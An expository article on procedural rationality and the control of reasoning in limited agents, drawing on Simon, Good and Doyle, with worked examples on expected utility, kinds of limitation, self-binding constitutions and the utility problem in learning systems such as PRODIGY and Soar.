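# Procedural rationality: how a limited reasoner can control its own reasoning

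## What procedural rationality is and how it departs from ideal decision theory

Procedural rationality is the rationality of how an agent reaches a choice, as distinct from the rationality of the choice itself. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, but it has limited time, memory and information, so thinking uses up resources it could have used for something else. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon named the idea in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). The computer scientist Jon Doyle gave it a more exact form for artificial intelligence in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992). In his version, an agent should make rational decisions about its own reasoning (what to think about, which method to use and when to stop). Researchers call this the control of reasoning, or metareasoning.

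In daily life the idea is close to common sense. A shopper who spent an afternoon working out which of two brands of salt to buy would be making a mistake, even if they chose the better salt. That mistake is hard to describe within the standard theory of rational choice, which has no term for the time and effort spent choosing.

### The ideal of expected utility

Decision theory starts from preferences among alternatives. Doyle states the minimum conditions in terms of weak preference, which means ranking one thing at least as high as another. Preferences must be complete, meaning that of any two alternatives, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. They must be consistent, so that an agent that weakly prefers B to A does not also strictly prefer A to B. They must also be transitive, so that an agent that weakly prefers B to A and C to B also weakly prefers C to A. Under these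 conditions, every finite set of alternatives contains at least one that ranks at least as high as every other, and a rational agent picks such an alternative. The conditions also let a theorist represent the ranking with numbers, called utilities, with higher numbers for better alternatives. At this stage, utilities show only the order of the alternatives, not how much better one is than another.

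Most choices have uncertain results, and for these the theory needs more. It adds a probability for each state of the world that might follow from a choice, and it uses utilities whose sizes mean something, so that one can add and average them. The expected utility of an alternative A is then

EU(A) = Σ p_A(S) × U(S)

where the sum runs over all the possible states S, p_A(S) is the probability of S if the agent chooses A, and U(S) is the utility of S. The rational choice is an alternative with the highest expected utility.

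The philosopher Patrick Suppes gives a small example in *The Measurement of Belief*. A bread distributor must decide how many loaves to buy before knowing whether it will rain. The table shows the distributor's payoffs in dollars, treated here as utilities, and the expected utility of each order at two illustrative probabilities of rain.

| Order | Rain | No rain | Expected, if rain has probability 0.4 | Expected, if rain has probability 0.7 |
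|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| 800 loaves | 19.00 | 24.00 | 22.00 | 20.50 |
| 900 loaves | 17.00 | 26.50 | 22.70 | 19.85 |

If the probability of rain is 0.4, he should buy 900 loaves, since 0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 26.50 = 22.70. If it is 0.7, he should buy 700. The middle order is best only when the probability is between about 0.56 and 0.6.

The usual argument for maximising expected utility is a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents a version that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In it, an agent compares prospects, which are lists of consequences with their probabilities. The agent's preferences must be complete and transitive. They must be continuous, which means that if Q ranks between P and R, some gamble between P and R is as good as Q. They must also satisfy independence, which means that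 if P is at least as good as Q, then P mixed with any third prospect is at least as good as Q mixed with that prospect in the same proportions. An agent whose preferences meet all these conditions ranks prospects by expected utility, even if it does not know the formula. The statistician L. J. Savage went further and derived both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices.

The theory applies to an agent's choices, however the agent reaches them. Doyle points out that an agent can therefore choose rationally by this standard without calculating anything. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes may make the choice that a full calculation would have produced. Even a fixed rule that always gives the same answer is rational on the occasions when that answer happens to be best. Doyle calls such choices "implicitly rational" and reserves "explicitly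 rational" for choices that an agent reaches by calculating and comparing. The fact that people rarely calculate is therefore no objection to the ideal. The difficulty lies in what an agent would need to have and know to reliably choose correctly.

### What the ideal takes for granted

An ideal agent would need what Doyle lists as probabilities for all contingencies and preferences among all possibilities, and in realistic problems an agent has few of either. He also notes that people who meet a situation they have never considered set about forming a preference, rather than concluding that they were irrational to lack one. Defenders of the ideal reply with "Dutch book" arguments, which show how a clever opponent could place bets with an agent whose beliefs or preferences have gaps and be certain to win. Doyle thinks these arguments have many weak points, and even a sound one would not supply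 the missing beliefs or preferences.

The strongest assumption is that an ideal agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes, a property that the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named logical omniscience. The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows how far this is from ordinary knowledge. A reader may know the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference but few of the theorems, though the axioms imply all of them. In another of Lipman's examples, someone can take $100 for certain or a bet that pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The number is written out in full, so he has all the information that determines the better option. An ideal agent would take that option, but a real person looking at the number would have no idea which it is. Unlike the bread distributor, he could not reduce his uncertainty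 by observing more of the world. He would have to work out the answer or find a machine to do it for him.

Probability theory makes the assumption hard to drop, because its rules give every logical truth a probability of one. An agent that obeys them must know for certain whether a given large number is prime, and cannot be 50 per cent confident that it is.

Savage, who proposed these axioms, illustrated the problem himself in the 1960s with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox". He was inclined to think it would, but could not prove it.

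If the prize for naming the digit correctly is $10, a blind guess among ten digits is worth $1 on average, and computing the digit is worth $10 minus the cost of computing it. So the computation is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9. This calculation gives each digit a probability of one tenth. But the definition of π determines the digit, so an agent that obeys decision theory already gives one digit a probability of one and the others zero. The theory therefore rules out the beliefs used to judge whether the computation is worthwhile. Ian Hacking, a philosopher who replied to Savage, rightly called the problem "entirely general", because it arises for any question that the agent's information answers in principle but that the agent has not yet worked out.

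Writers have responded to this problem in several ways. Lipman lets the agent treat some logically impossible states as possible until it has reasoned its way to excluding them, an approach he traces to Hacking's answer to Savage. The statistician I. J. Good suggested treating the reasoner as unsure about what an accomplice knows, where the accomplice knows the mathematical truth but withholds part of it. Uncertainty of that sort breaks no rule of probability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the suggestion as a trick that changes the subject. Other writers keep logical omniscience as the standard and measure how far an actual agent falls short of it. Still others reject part of the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists doubt that complete consistency is an appropriate norm for humans, because no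 human could check all of their beliefs for consistency.

Of these replies, admitting impossible states is the most useful for a theory of limited reasoners, because it gives thinking a purpose. In Lipman's model, a computation works much like an experiment. The agent does not know the result in advance, and learning it rules out some of the states that seemed possible before. The agent can ask beforehand whether the result is likely to be worth the trouble, which an ideal agent never has any reason to ask.

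### Simon, Good and Doyle

Simon noticed that economists and psychologists meant different things by "rational". He defined behaviour as substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals within the limits that the conditions impose. Once the agent's goals are fixed, the environment determines the rational behaviour, so an economist who knows both can work it out without learning any psychology. Psychologists usually mean procedural rationality. Behaviour is procedurally rational, Simon writes, "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation", so one cannot judge it without knowing how the agent arrived at it.

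Simon's first example is the diet problem, which is to find the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals and keeps calories between two bounds, given the prices and compositions of the available foods. This is a problem in linear programming, the mathematics of maximising or minimising a simple sum under simple constraints, and the standard simplex algorithm solves it. From the substantive point of view, only the resulting diet matters, and Simon says that there is only one right answer. Someone taking the procedural point of view has little interest in the diet itself and wants to know how the solver found it and whether another method would have taken less work.

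A good procedure for the diet problem finds the best answer, but this is harder to achieve in the travelling-salesman problem. A salesman has to visit a number of cities and return home by the shortest route. He could find it by listing every route and measuring each, but with 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips, and a machine that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly two years. With 30 cities it would need more than a hundred trillion years. Simon concluded that computing the optimum was infeasible for problems of any substantial size. This was too pessimistic, since much cleverer exact methods have solved problems with far more than 30 cities. But no known method is sure to be fast on every large case, and Simon was right that telling a salesman to take the shortest route doesn't help if he has no practical way to find it. A theory of rationality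 for such problems therefore has to be about procedures. Simon also argued that it should seek good solutions instead of the best one, which is a separate and more contentious step.

One of Simon's remarks connects his distinction to the puzzle about π. He writes that questions of computational efficiency do not arise for an omniscient being, because it knows the consequences of its premises as soon as it has the premises. So procedural rationality has a subject matter only if we drop the assumption of logical omniscience, since only then can a being reason well or badly.

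Either property can be present without the other. A gambler who backs a winning horse because he likes its name may have chosen well for his purposes, but his procedure was worthless. A doctor with ten minutes to decide may use the time as well as anyone could and still pick the worse treatment.

Good's *Rational Decisions* (1992) reprints a paper based on a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good kept maximising expected utility as the ordinary principle of rationality in that paper, but observed that applying its rules takes time and effort, which real agents have an interest in limiting. By 1971 he had distinguished Type 1 rationality, the ordinary ideal, from Type 2 rationality, which consists in making ideal decisions while taking into account the cost of deliberation.

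Doyle (1992) equates Good's distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 rationality with Simon's distinction between substantive and procedural rationality. On this account, Type 2 or procedural rationality takes the costs of deliberation into account, while Type 1 or substantive rationality ignores them. Equating the two distinctions is convenient, and much of the later work on the control of reasoning depends on it, but the definitions do not quite match. Good's Type 2 agent still maximises, but includes the costs of deliberation in the calculation. Simon asks only for appropriate deliberation, which allows for an agent that follows sensible rules of thumb and maximises nothing. Conversely, some behaviour does well once the costs of deliberation are counted but may not meet Simon's definition. Doyle mentions the soldier who throws himself to the ground at the whistle of a shell. The habit takes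 little effort and may save his life, whereas stopping to judge whether the shell is dangerous could kill him. But it is doubtful that the habit is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation", unless the deliberation took place in training. Doyle's 1998 encyclopedia entry, *Bounded Rationality*, more accurately calls Good's distinction only "related" to Simon's. From here on, "procedural rationality" has Doyle's sense, which counts the costs of deliberation, except where Simon's looser sense is at issue.

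Doyle's own account starts from the agent's limitations. Some, such as the speed of light, are beyond anyone's control. An agent can relax others, though doing so takes resources, by gathering more information, obtaining more time or reorganising how it stores what it knows. Procedural rationality, as he describes it, arises when an agent rationally controls its reasoning to shape these variable limitations and make itself as rational overall as possible. It decides which inferences to draw, which methods to apply and how long to keep applying them.

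Logic doesn't help with decisions of this kind. Doyle sums up the guidance available to a purely logical reasoner as "If it's sound, do it!" Such a reasoner would draw endless valid conclusions that nobody needs, because a worthless inference can have the same form as a valuable one. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know what its conclusions are for. It may do best to answer "I don't know" at once and save the time for a question it can answer, or to settle for a rough figure because the exact one would arrive too late. The measure is again utility, which covers the time and other resources the computation uses as well as its benefit and risk. Running time alone is a poor guide, since a slow computation may be worth running and a quick one may be useless.

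Doyle warns that an agent that controls its reasoning by calculating at every step which inference to draw next may spend more time on the calculation than it saves, and deciding how much time to spend on such decisions threatens to start an infinite regress.

### A coin or a calculation

Doyle illustrates the difference between the ideal and the limited agent with a choice between two methods of deciding, flipping a coin or calculating the rational choice exactly. He gives no figures, but suppose there are two options, one right and one wrong. Choosing the right option in time is worth 10, and a wrong or late answer is worth 0.

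A coin picks the right option half the time, so it yields 5 in expectation. The exact calculation always gives the right answer if it finishes, so its expected yield is 10 times the chance that it finishes before the deadline. Calculating is therefore better than flipping the coin only if that chance is above one half. An agent with unlimited speed is certain to finish and get 10, so flipping a coin would be irrational. A slow agent might have only a 0.3 chance of finishing. Calculating would then yield 3 in expectation, so the slow agent should flip the coin. A faster agent with the same goals, options and deadline might have a 0.9 chance, in which case it should calculate, because the expected yield of 9 is 4 more than the coin's.

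So the same method is rational for one agent and irrational for another, although nothing in the world outside them differs. This could not happen under Simon's substantive standard, where the agent's goals are the only thing about the agent that matters. Doyle says that what is rational for one agent may directly conflict with what is rational for an agent with different limitations, or with none. He thinks chess shows this most clearly. A player who searches further ahead keeps finding new threats and opportunities, and may judge a move good, then bad, then good again. Each judgment can be reasonable for a player who has to stop searching at that depth.

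The example also depends on which methods are available. An agent that can tell when the deadline is near could calculate until the last moment and flip a coin only if the calculation has not finished. For the slow agent this yields 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, better than the coin alone, and for the fast one 9.5. If calculating uses up nothing but the waiting time, both agents should use this method, and the contrast between them disappears. The contrast returns if calculating uses up something else, such as effort. If that effort lowers the payoff by 2, the slow agent gets 4.5 from trying to calculate and 5 from the coin, so it should flip at once. The fast agent gets 7.5 from trying, so it should calculate.

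The slow agent could also buy a faster processor. Suppose this raised its chance of finishing from 0.3 to 0.9. Its best result would go from 5 to 7.5, so the processor would be worth buying at any price below 2.5. A cheaper upgrade that raised the chance only to 0.4 would be worth nothing on this problem, because the attempt would still yield no more than the coin does.

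## Which limitations can be relaxed at a price and which are fixed

The slow agent that considers buying a faster processor is deciding whether to pay to relax a limitation. Doyle divides a reasoner's limitations into five kinds: informational, resource, organisational, physical and metaphysical. An agent or its designer can relax the first three to some degree by giving up something else, but the last two are fixed. Procedural rationality applies only where there is a choice, so the division separates the limitations an agent can sensibly try to reduce from those it has to plan around.

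### Information, resources and organisation

Informational limitations come in four forms: incompleteness, inertia, inconsistency and indeterminacy.

Incompleteness covers missing facts, probabilities and preferences. The agent can fill some gaps by calculation alone, such as whether Lipman's 500-digit number is prime. When nothing it believes settles the question, it has to observe something or simply make up its mind. Doyle suggests that a choice made while gaps remain is rational if it is best under every set of probabilities and utilities that fits the agent's beliefs, and "reasonable" if it is best under at least one.

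Suppose the bread distributor knows only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5. Ordering 900 loaves is best throughout that range, so the order is rational even though he doesn't know the exact probability, and a sharper estimate within the range wouldn't help him. If he knows only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.8, each of the three orders is best somewhere in the range. All three are then reasonable, but none is rational, so he has a reason to pay for a forecast.

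Inertia is the tendency of beliefs to lag behind new information, because revising them takes time and effort. An agent can reduce the lag by putting more effort into revision, but some lag is worth keeping. If a conservative agent believes both P and Q and then learns that they cannot both be true, it gives up only one of them instead of both. Doyle argues that the justification for this is economic, since logic doesn't determine which beliefs should persist. A belief that took a lot of work to derive may be useful again. It can even be sensible to keep useless beliefs, if finding them would use more resources than storing them.

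An agent's information can become inconsistent when it draws on authorities who disagree or applies rules of thumb that conflict. The agent can find the conflict and discard something, though the search may take more effort than the conflict justifies. It can also leave the conflict in place and act on a consistent subset of its stored information. A credulous agent provisionally picks a side, while a sceptical one uses neither. The sceptical agent avoids relying on the wrong side but also misses the chance to rely on the right one, so neither policy is best in every case.

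Indeterminacy means that an agent's beliefs or preferences seem to change with its situation, as when someone accepts a risk at work that they would refuse at home. A complex agent may be in several such situations at once. It could try to settle on a single view for all of them, but it would then have to consult all of its knowledge at every step. Doyle points out that the reason for dividing knowledge among separate contexts is to avoid doing this.

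The obvious resource limitations are time and memory. Few tasks have a fixed upper limit on time. A doctor in an emergency room has much less time than a doctor in an office, and people can sometimes postpone a deadline, or speed up a processor if they accept more errors. Memory is harder to extend far enough. An agent that assigned a separate probability to every combination of n yes-or-no facts would need 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is about a million for 20 facts and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In practice designers assume that most facts do not depend directly on one another. If each of the 300 depends directly on at most three others, 2,400 numbers are enough, but the agent's beliefs are then only as good as that assumption. Savage proposed reasoning about "small worlds", which group together situations that differ only in ways the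 agent can ignore when making the decision.

Doyle also counts other people's effort and patience as a resource, though computer scientists often leave them out. A program that helps a user may have to decide whether asking a question would annoy the user more than making them wait while it works out the answer.

Organisational limitations come from how the reasoner is built. Speed and memory size measure this only crudely. An agent that can reuse results it has proved has an advantage over an equally fast agent that must start every proof from the axioms. Many architectures also let an agent acquire new procedures, or combine several operations into a single faster one. In *Cognitive Economy*, Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr name abstraction and caching (storing results for reuse) among the ways an intelligent system can increase its capacities.

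| Limitation | What relaxes it | What that costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete information | Observing, calculating, settling on a preference | Time, effort, sometimes a fee | The many questions the agent never reaches |
| Inertia | Revising beliefs more often | Time taken from acting | A lag whenever news arrives too fast |
| Inconsistency | Finding a conflict and dropping a belief | The search, and the risk of dropping the wrong belief | Conflicts that nobody has noticed |
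| Indeterminacy | Settling on one view for every situation | Consulting far more knowledge at each step | Views that still shift with the situation |
| Time | A later deadline or a faster processor | Delay, money or more errors | A deadline of some sort |
| Memory | More storage or coarser descriptions | Money, slower retrieval or lost detail | A finite store |
| Organisation | New methods, stored results or a redesign | Time to learn or rebuild, then upkeep | The limits of the new design |

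### Spending a budget and enlarging it

By controlling its reasoning, a reasoner can make better use of the resources it has, or use some of them now to gain more resources or a better method. Doyle's phrase about shaping variable limitations covers both, but only the second relaxes a limit.

Suppose an assistant has an hour to answer questions from a box of unsorted files. Each question takes three minutes, so the assistant can answer 20. If 30 questions are waiting, good control means picking the 20 that matter most. This may be very valuable, but it doesn't raise the limit. If sorting the files took 15 minutes and cut the time per question to two minutes, the assistant could answer 22 questions in the remaining 45 minutes.

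In *Mental Constitutions and Limited Rationality*, Doyle (1989) describes the usual conception of rational control as a series of choices about which lines of inference to pursue and which to abandon. He thinks this conception is sound as far as it goes but obscures the limits that change only slowly, such as habits.

The assistant's case also shows that whether a limitation is variable or fixed depends on how much time is available. Sorting the files first breaks even at 45 minutes, when either method yields 15 answers. In half an hour, it would yield seven answers instead of ten, and in an eight-hour day, 232 instead of 160. An assistant with only ten minutes could not finish sorting, so its rate would be fixed at one answer every three minutes.

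Economists make the same distinction between the short run, when a firm must use the factory it has, and the long run, when it can build another. During a game, a chess player can only decide how to use the time on the clock, but over a winter the same player can study openings. The designer of a chess program has even more freedom, and can choose any program the hardware could run. So Doyle's claim that an agent can relax the informational, resource and organisational limitations needs to be qualified by how much time is available and who makes the decision.

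### Limits that no payment moves

Physical limitations are the easiest to recognise. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 10 centimetres during one tick of a processor that ticks three billion times a second. Doyle notes that the speed of light was already distorting some computer designs when he wrote. A designer can shorten delays by placing parts closer together, but cannot raise the limit itself. The universe also has a finite amount of matter and energy, which limits how much any agent could store. Most reasoners are nowhere near these limits, which matter to them chiefly as proof that an agent with unlimited speed and memory is impossible, however much its designer spends.

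Doyle uses "metaphysical limitations" to mean that rationality itself may not be well defined. If our intuitions about rationality conflict, no theory can satisfy them all, and even an agent with unlimited resources would face the same problem.

His main example is a theorem that the mathematician John Milnor published in 1954. Milnor considered choices in which the agent knows the possible states of the world but has no probabilities for them. He listed properties that a good rule for such choices should have and proved that no rule has them all. Each of the standard rules has only some of them. The following payoffs illustrate the conflict.

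| Option | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

One rule treats the states as equally likely and compares averages, so it picks A, by 3 to 2.5. But if the agent splits dry weather into two states, dry with wind and dry without, the averages become 2 for A and 3 for B, and the choice flips although only the description has changed. Another rule picks the option with the best worst case, which is B. If someone promises the agent 10 extra in dry weather whatever it chooses, the worst cases become 6 for A and 1 for B, and the rule switches to A because of a gift that has no bearing on the choice. A third rule minimises the largest regret, the gap between what the agent gets and the best it could have got in that state. The largest regret is 4 for A and 5 for B, so the rule picks A. If we add an option C that pays 0 in rain and 8 when dry, the largest regrets become 8 for A,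 5 for B and 6 for C, so the rule now picks B over A because of an option it doesn't pick.

An agent can sometimes use more information or computation to get a trustworthy forecast for a particular case. It then has probabilities and can maximise expected utility. But where no evidence bears on the probabilities, it has to choose which of the desirable properties to give up, and more information or computation will not help it choose.

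A similar difficulty arises when an agent has several values and needs a single ranking. Someone comparing three flats might rank them X, Y, Z by rent, Y, Z, X by distance from work, and Z, X, Y by quiet. If the person ranks one flat above another when two of the three criteria favour it, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so there is no best flat. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result of this kind for voting. It covers methods that turn any set of separate rankings of three or more options into one consistent overall ranking. If such a method follows the separate rankings where they all agree, and ranks any two options only by how the separate rankings place those two, then it must be a dictatorship, in which the same one of the separate rankings always decides. Doyle reports that an analogous result holds for combining the values of a single agent.

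The result applies only to rankings, so the person can avoid it by converting the criteria into amounts of money. If they decide that ten minutes less travel is worth £50 a month in rent, and set a similar rate for quiet, adding up the amounts gives a consistent order. But philosophers who hold that there are several ultimate goods with no common scale would say that nothing makes one set of rates correct. If they are right, the person could not find the correct rates even with more money or computing power.

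Doyle and the computer scientist Michael Wellman (1991) applied this to reasoning itself in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*. A reasoner that draws conclusions from rules with exceptions needs criteria for deciding between conflicting rules. It might prefer the more specific rule or the one from the more reliable source. Each criterion ranks the possible sets of conclusions, so combining the criteria has the same form as Arrow's problem. Doyle and Wellman proved that any universal theory of this kind must violate at least one reasonable principle of rational reasoning. In his encyclopedia entry, Doyle concludes that any automatic method for handling conflicting information will misbehave in some situations. The theorem doesn't establish how often this will happen. A system built for one narrow task may never meet a troublesome combination, so Doyle concludes only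 that there may be no inference system that is good for all tasks.

### Constitutions, and the gains from binding oneself

Some limits exist because someone imposed them. Doyle calls the states an agent may be in and the operations it may perform the agent's constitution. The agent cannot change one part of its constitution, typically a weak background logic that requires its beliefs to be consistent in certain ways and to include certain consequences. The rest consists of what Doyle calls laws of thought, which are rules about its own mental states that the agent can adopt or abandon.

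In his formal version, a state is a set of attitudes (beliefs, desires and intentions), and the constitution determines which sets are legal. Suppose an agent can hold only three beliefs about an animal: that it is a bird, that it is a penguin and that it flies. There are eight combinations of these, including the empty one. The fixed logic requires an agent that believes "penguin" to believe "bird" as well, and forbids believing "penguin" and "flies" together. The agent has also adopted a law of thought that whenever it believes "bird" and does not believe "penguin", it must believe "flies". Four combinations are then legal: no beliefs at all, "flies" alone, "bird" with "flies", and "bird" with "penguin".

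If the agent believes that the animal is a flying bird and then learns that it is a penguin, the only legal state that contains the new belief is "bird" with "penguin". The agent must therefore drop "flies", although it set out only to add a belief. Doyle calls such automatic changes constitutional reasoning. The agent makes them whether or not they are worthwhile on that occasion, and would make them even with unlimited time. Doyle therefore denies that limited rationality is just ideal rationality with too few resources.

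The agent could repeal the law about birds, but not the logic. The designer, however, could have written a different logic and could still replace this one, so the fixed part of a constitution is not a fixed limitation in the sense that the speed of light is.

A constitution takes options away from the agent, so it can make the agent less rational on a given occasion. Doyle thinks an agent may still gain from one, because what is best in the short run often differs from what is best in the long run, and working out the long-run consequences each time takes a lot of effort. His example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and knew that anyone who heard it would steer towards them and die. He had his crew tie him to the mast, which removed the option of steering towards them.

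Ulysses and the creature of habit benefit from constraints for different reasons, though Doyle treats them together. Ulysses foresees that his preferences will change for the worse, so tying himself up would help him even if thinking took no time or effort. He must also be unable to undo the restraint at the critical moment. Similarly, a law of thought would not restrain an agent that could repeal it as soon as it became inconvenient. A habit or default rule helps because it saves the time and effort of thinking, and letting the agent set it aside when the stakes are high does no harm.

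A default rule is a standing assumption, such as that a shop will be open on a weekday. Suppose checking takes one minute and a wasted trip takes 20. If the shop is closed one weekday in 50, acting on the assumption wastes 0.4 minutes on average, less than the minute spent checking. If it is closed one weekday in ten, the assumption wastes two minutes on average, and checking is better. Doyle describes default rules as "compiled" decisions, made once so that the agent need not make them again. He cites work by the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg, who compared the effort of planning with and without defaults that supply plausible halfway points, and derived conditions under which the defaults reduce the total effort. In most such work the designer chooses the defaults. When Doyle wrote, there was little research on how an agent could choose good ones for itself.

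### When relaxing a limit backfires

An agent that learns new rules from its own experience changes its organisation. In the 1980s researchers found that this could make a problem-solver slower, because using the learned rules can take more time than they save. Kim and Rosenbloom describe this as the utility problem in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*.

A rule for guiding search takes time even when it does not apply, because the system has to check whether it does. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that such a rule must save more time in total than the system spends testing whether it applies. If a rule saves 100 milliseconds each time it applies, but applies only once in 50 tests, it saves an average of two milliseconds per test. If each test takes three milliseconds, the system would be faster without the rule.

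The computer scientist Steven Minton built this calculation into PRODIGY, a program that makes plans by searching through sequences of actions. After solving a problem, PRODIGY generated an explanation of why a choice had succeeded or failed, and turned it into a rule for similar choices. It then monitored each rule in use and discarded those that took more time than they appeared to save. Zito-Wolf (1991), in a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, reports that the program typically kept only about 20 per cent of its rules and, with those, solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a workshop). This was close to what hand-written rules achieved. Performance depended heavily on the monitoring, and also on a step that simplified the rules to make them faster to test.

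Relaxing the limit helped, provided that the system discarded four-fifths of what it had learned. Zito-Wolf points out that the monitoring was imperfect, because the program could credit useless rules with some of the benefit of good ones and so misjudge both. The domains were simple, and the results did not clearly show the benefit growing with problem size, as one would expect from rules that cut down a search. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, found that this style of learning fails to speed up problem-solving in some domains because it relies on finding nonrecursive explanations. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, replaced Minton's monitoring with a statistical method that builds up a set of rules in stages, since a rule's value depends on the planner to which the system adds it.

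Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured the effect in Soar, another system, intended as a basis for general intelligence. Soar learns by "chunking". After solving a subproblem, it stores a rule, or chunk, that goes directly from the relevant features of the situation to the answer. The researchers ran eight tasks before and after chunking and measured separately how many actions Soar needed and how long each action took.

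| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | about 7 times | 0.99 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 times | about 17 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | about 17 times | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.27 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.16 |
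| Water jug | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.22 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.04 |

Chunking looked excellent in every task when measured by the number of actions. Yet the magic square task took four times as long as before once the system had learned just five chunks. The four slow tasks were the only ones, among several dozen in the project's history, with chunks that were slow to run, so chunking usually helped. But the system had no warning when it was about to learn such a chunk.

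Testing a rule took a lot of computation because Soar looks for every way the rule's conditions could match the contents of its working memory. If each of D conditions can match in B ways, the number of partial matches can grow as B to the power D. In the grid task, the system learned a single general rule for finding points four steps away. On a large grid, 256 four-step paths lead to only 25 different points, and the matcher traced all 256 paths.

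Tambe and colleagues solved this problem by stopping programmers from giving one attribute several values at once. Instead of being "connected to" four neighbours, a point had one neighbour "up", one "down" and so on. Each rule then follows a single path, and the work of testing it grows only in proportion to its length. The restricted rules are less general, so on a five-by-five grid with six-step paths, Soar needed 142 restricted chunks to cover what 17 unrestricted ones had covered. Yet its time per action only about doubled, compared with a ninefold increase without the restriction. In the worst case, a branching tree in which each path leads to a different end, the restricted rules take as much work in total as the general one, but the work builds up gradually as the system meets new branches, instead of arriving all at once with a single rule. The restriction is a constitution in Doyle's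 sense, imposed by the designer, and it speeds up the system by limiting what the system may represent.

Kim and Rosenbloom later argued that the restriction was stronger than necessary. They traced much of the extra computation to the learning procedure, which discarded information that had made the original problem-solving efficient. For instance, to make a new rule more general, the procedure left out the knowledge that had guided the search, so the matcher explored paths that the original search had skipped. When they changed the procedure to keep such information, they could prove that using a learned rule never takes more computation than the problem-solving it replaces, though some rules became more specialised. They also report that the computation needed to handle very many rules had turned out to be manageable. One system had learned over a million rules, and the computation it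 needed grew more slowly than the number of rules.

Both repairs protect running time, but a learned rule can also lower the quality of solutions. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, describe problem-solvers that miss a better solution because a learned rule supplies an adequate one first. The original knowledge could still have produced the better solution, but the system no longer looks for it.

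### Hard cases for the classification

Doyle's five kinds leave no obvious place for problems that are inherently hard or impossible to solve. The clearest example of an impossible problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program, run on a particular input, will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a tester existed, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and use the tester to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. It would then run forever if the answer was yes and stop if the answer was no. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop, so the tester cannot exist.

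Undecidability is a fixed limitation, because more time, more memory or a better architecture would not remove it. It is a mathematical limit, and the list needs a sixth entry for limits of this kind. It isn't physical, because it would hold even in a universe with infinite matter and no limit on speed. It also differs from Doyle's metaphysical cases, in which the target is unclear, because here the target is clear but no method always reaches it.

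The only fixed limitation here is that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Many programs clearly stop or clearly run for ever, and an agent can settle more cases with more computation. It can also write its own programs in a restricted language, in which the number of times each loop runs is set before the loop starts, so every program stops. The agent can no longer write some programs, but it never has to check whether the ones it writes will stop, which is another case in which an agent gains by restricting itself.

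Intractable problems, such as the travelling-salesman problem, can be solved in principle, but the work grows so fast with their size that better hardware helps little. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a machine a thousand times faster can only go from size 50 to size 60 in the same time. The limit can be relaxed, but each small increase in size multiplies the computing power needed. Testing Soar's rules is one of these problems. Tambe and colleagues note that it is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. They rejected massive parallelism as a solution because, however many processors a machine has, some of these tests would exceed its capacity.

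Doyle warns against reading too much into such results. Industry solves NP-hard problems every day without special trouble, sometimes because the worst instances are rare and sometimes because practitioners follow unspoken conventions that keep them from arising. He suggests that a designer of chess programs would learn more from strategies that look at most eight moves ahead than from the standard classes of computational difficulty. An agent can often get around intractability by changing the problem, for example by accepting an approximate answer or avoiding awkward instances, but it then gives up accuracy or scope, not just time. Choosing which computation to run next can also be intractable, in which case the controller faces the same trade-off as the reasoner it controls.

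It is hard to tell what kind of limit applies to human attention. Cognitive control is the capacity to act on a chosen goal despite habit or distraction, as when someone names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People can do very few such tasks at once, and psychologists have often treated the capacity as a scarce resource, like a small memory. Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing Constraints on the Capacity for Cognitive Control*, suggest that the limit may instead result from trade-offs in how neural networks learn and work. A network that uses the same internal representations for several tasks learns new tasks faster, but the tasks interfere with one another if it attempts them together. Separate representations would allow more multitasking but make learning slower. Similarly, focusing more intensely on one task makes it harder to switch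 to another.

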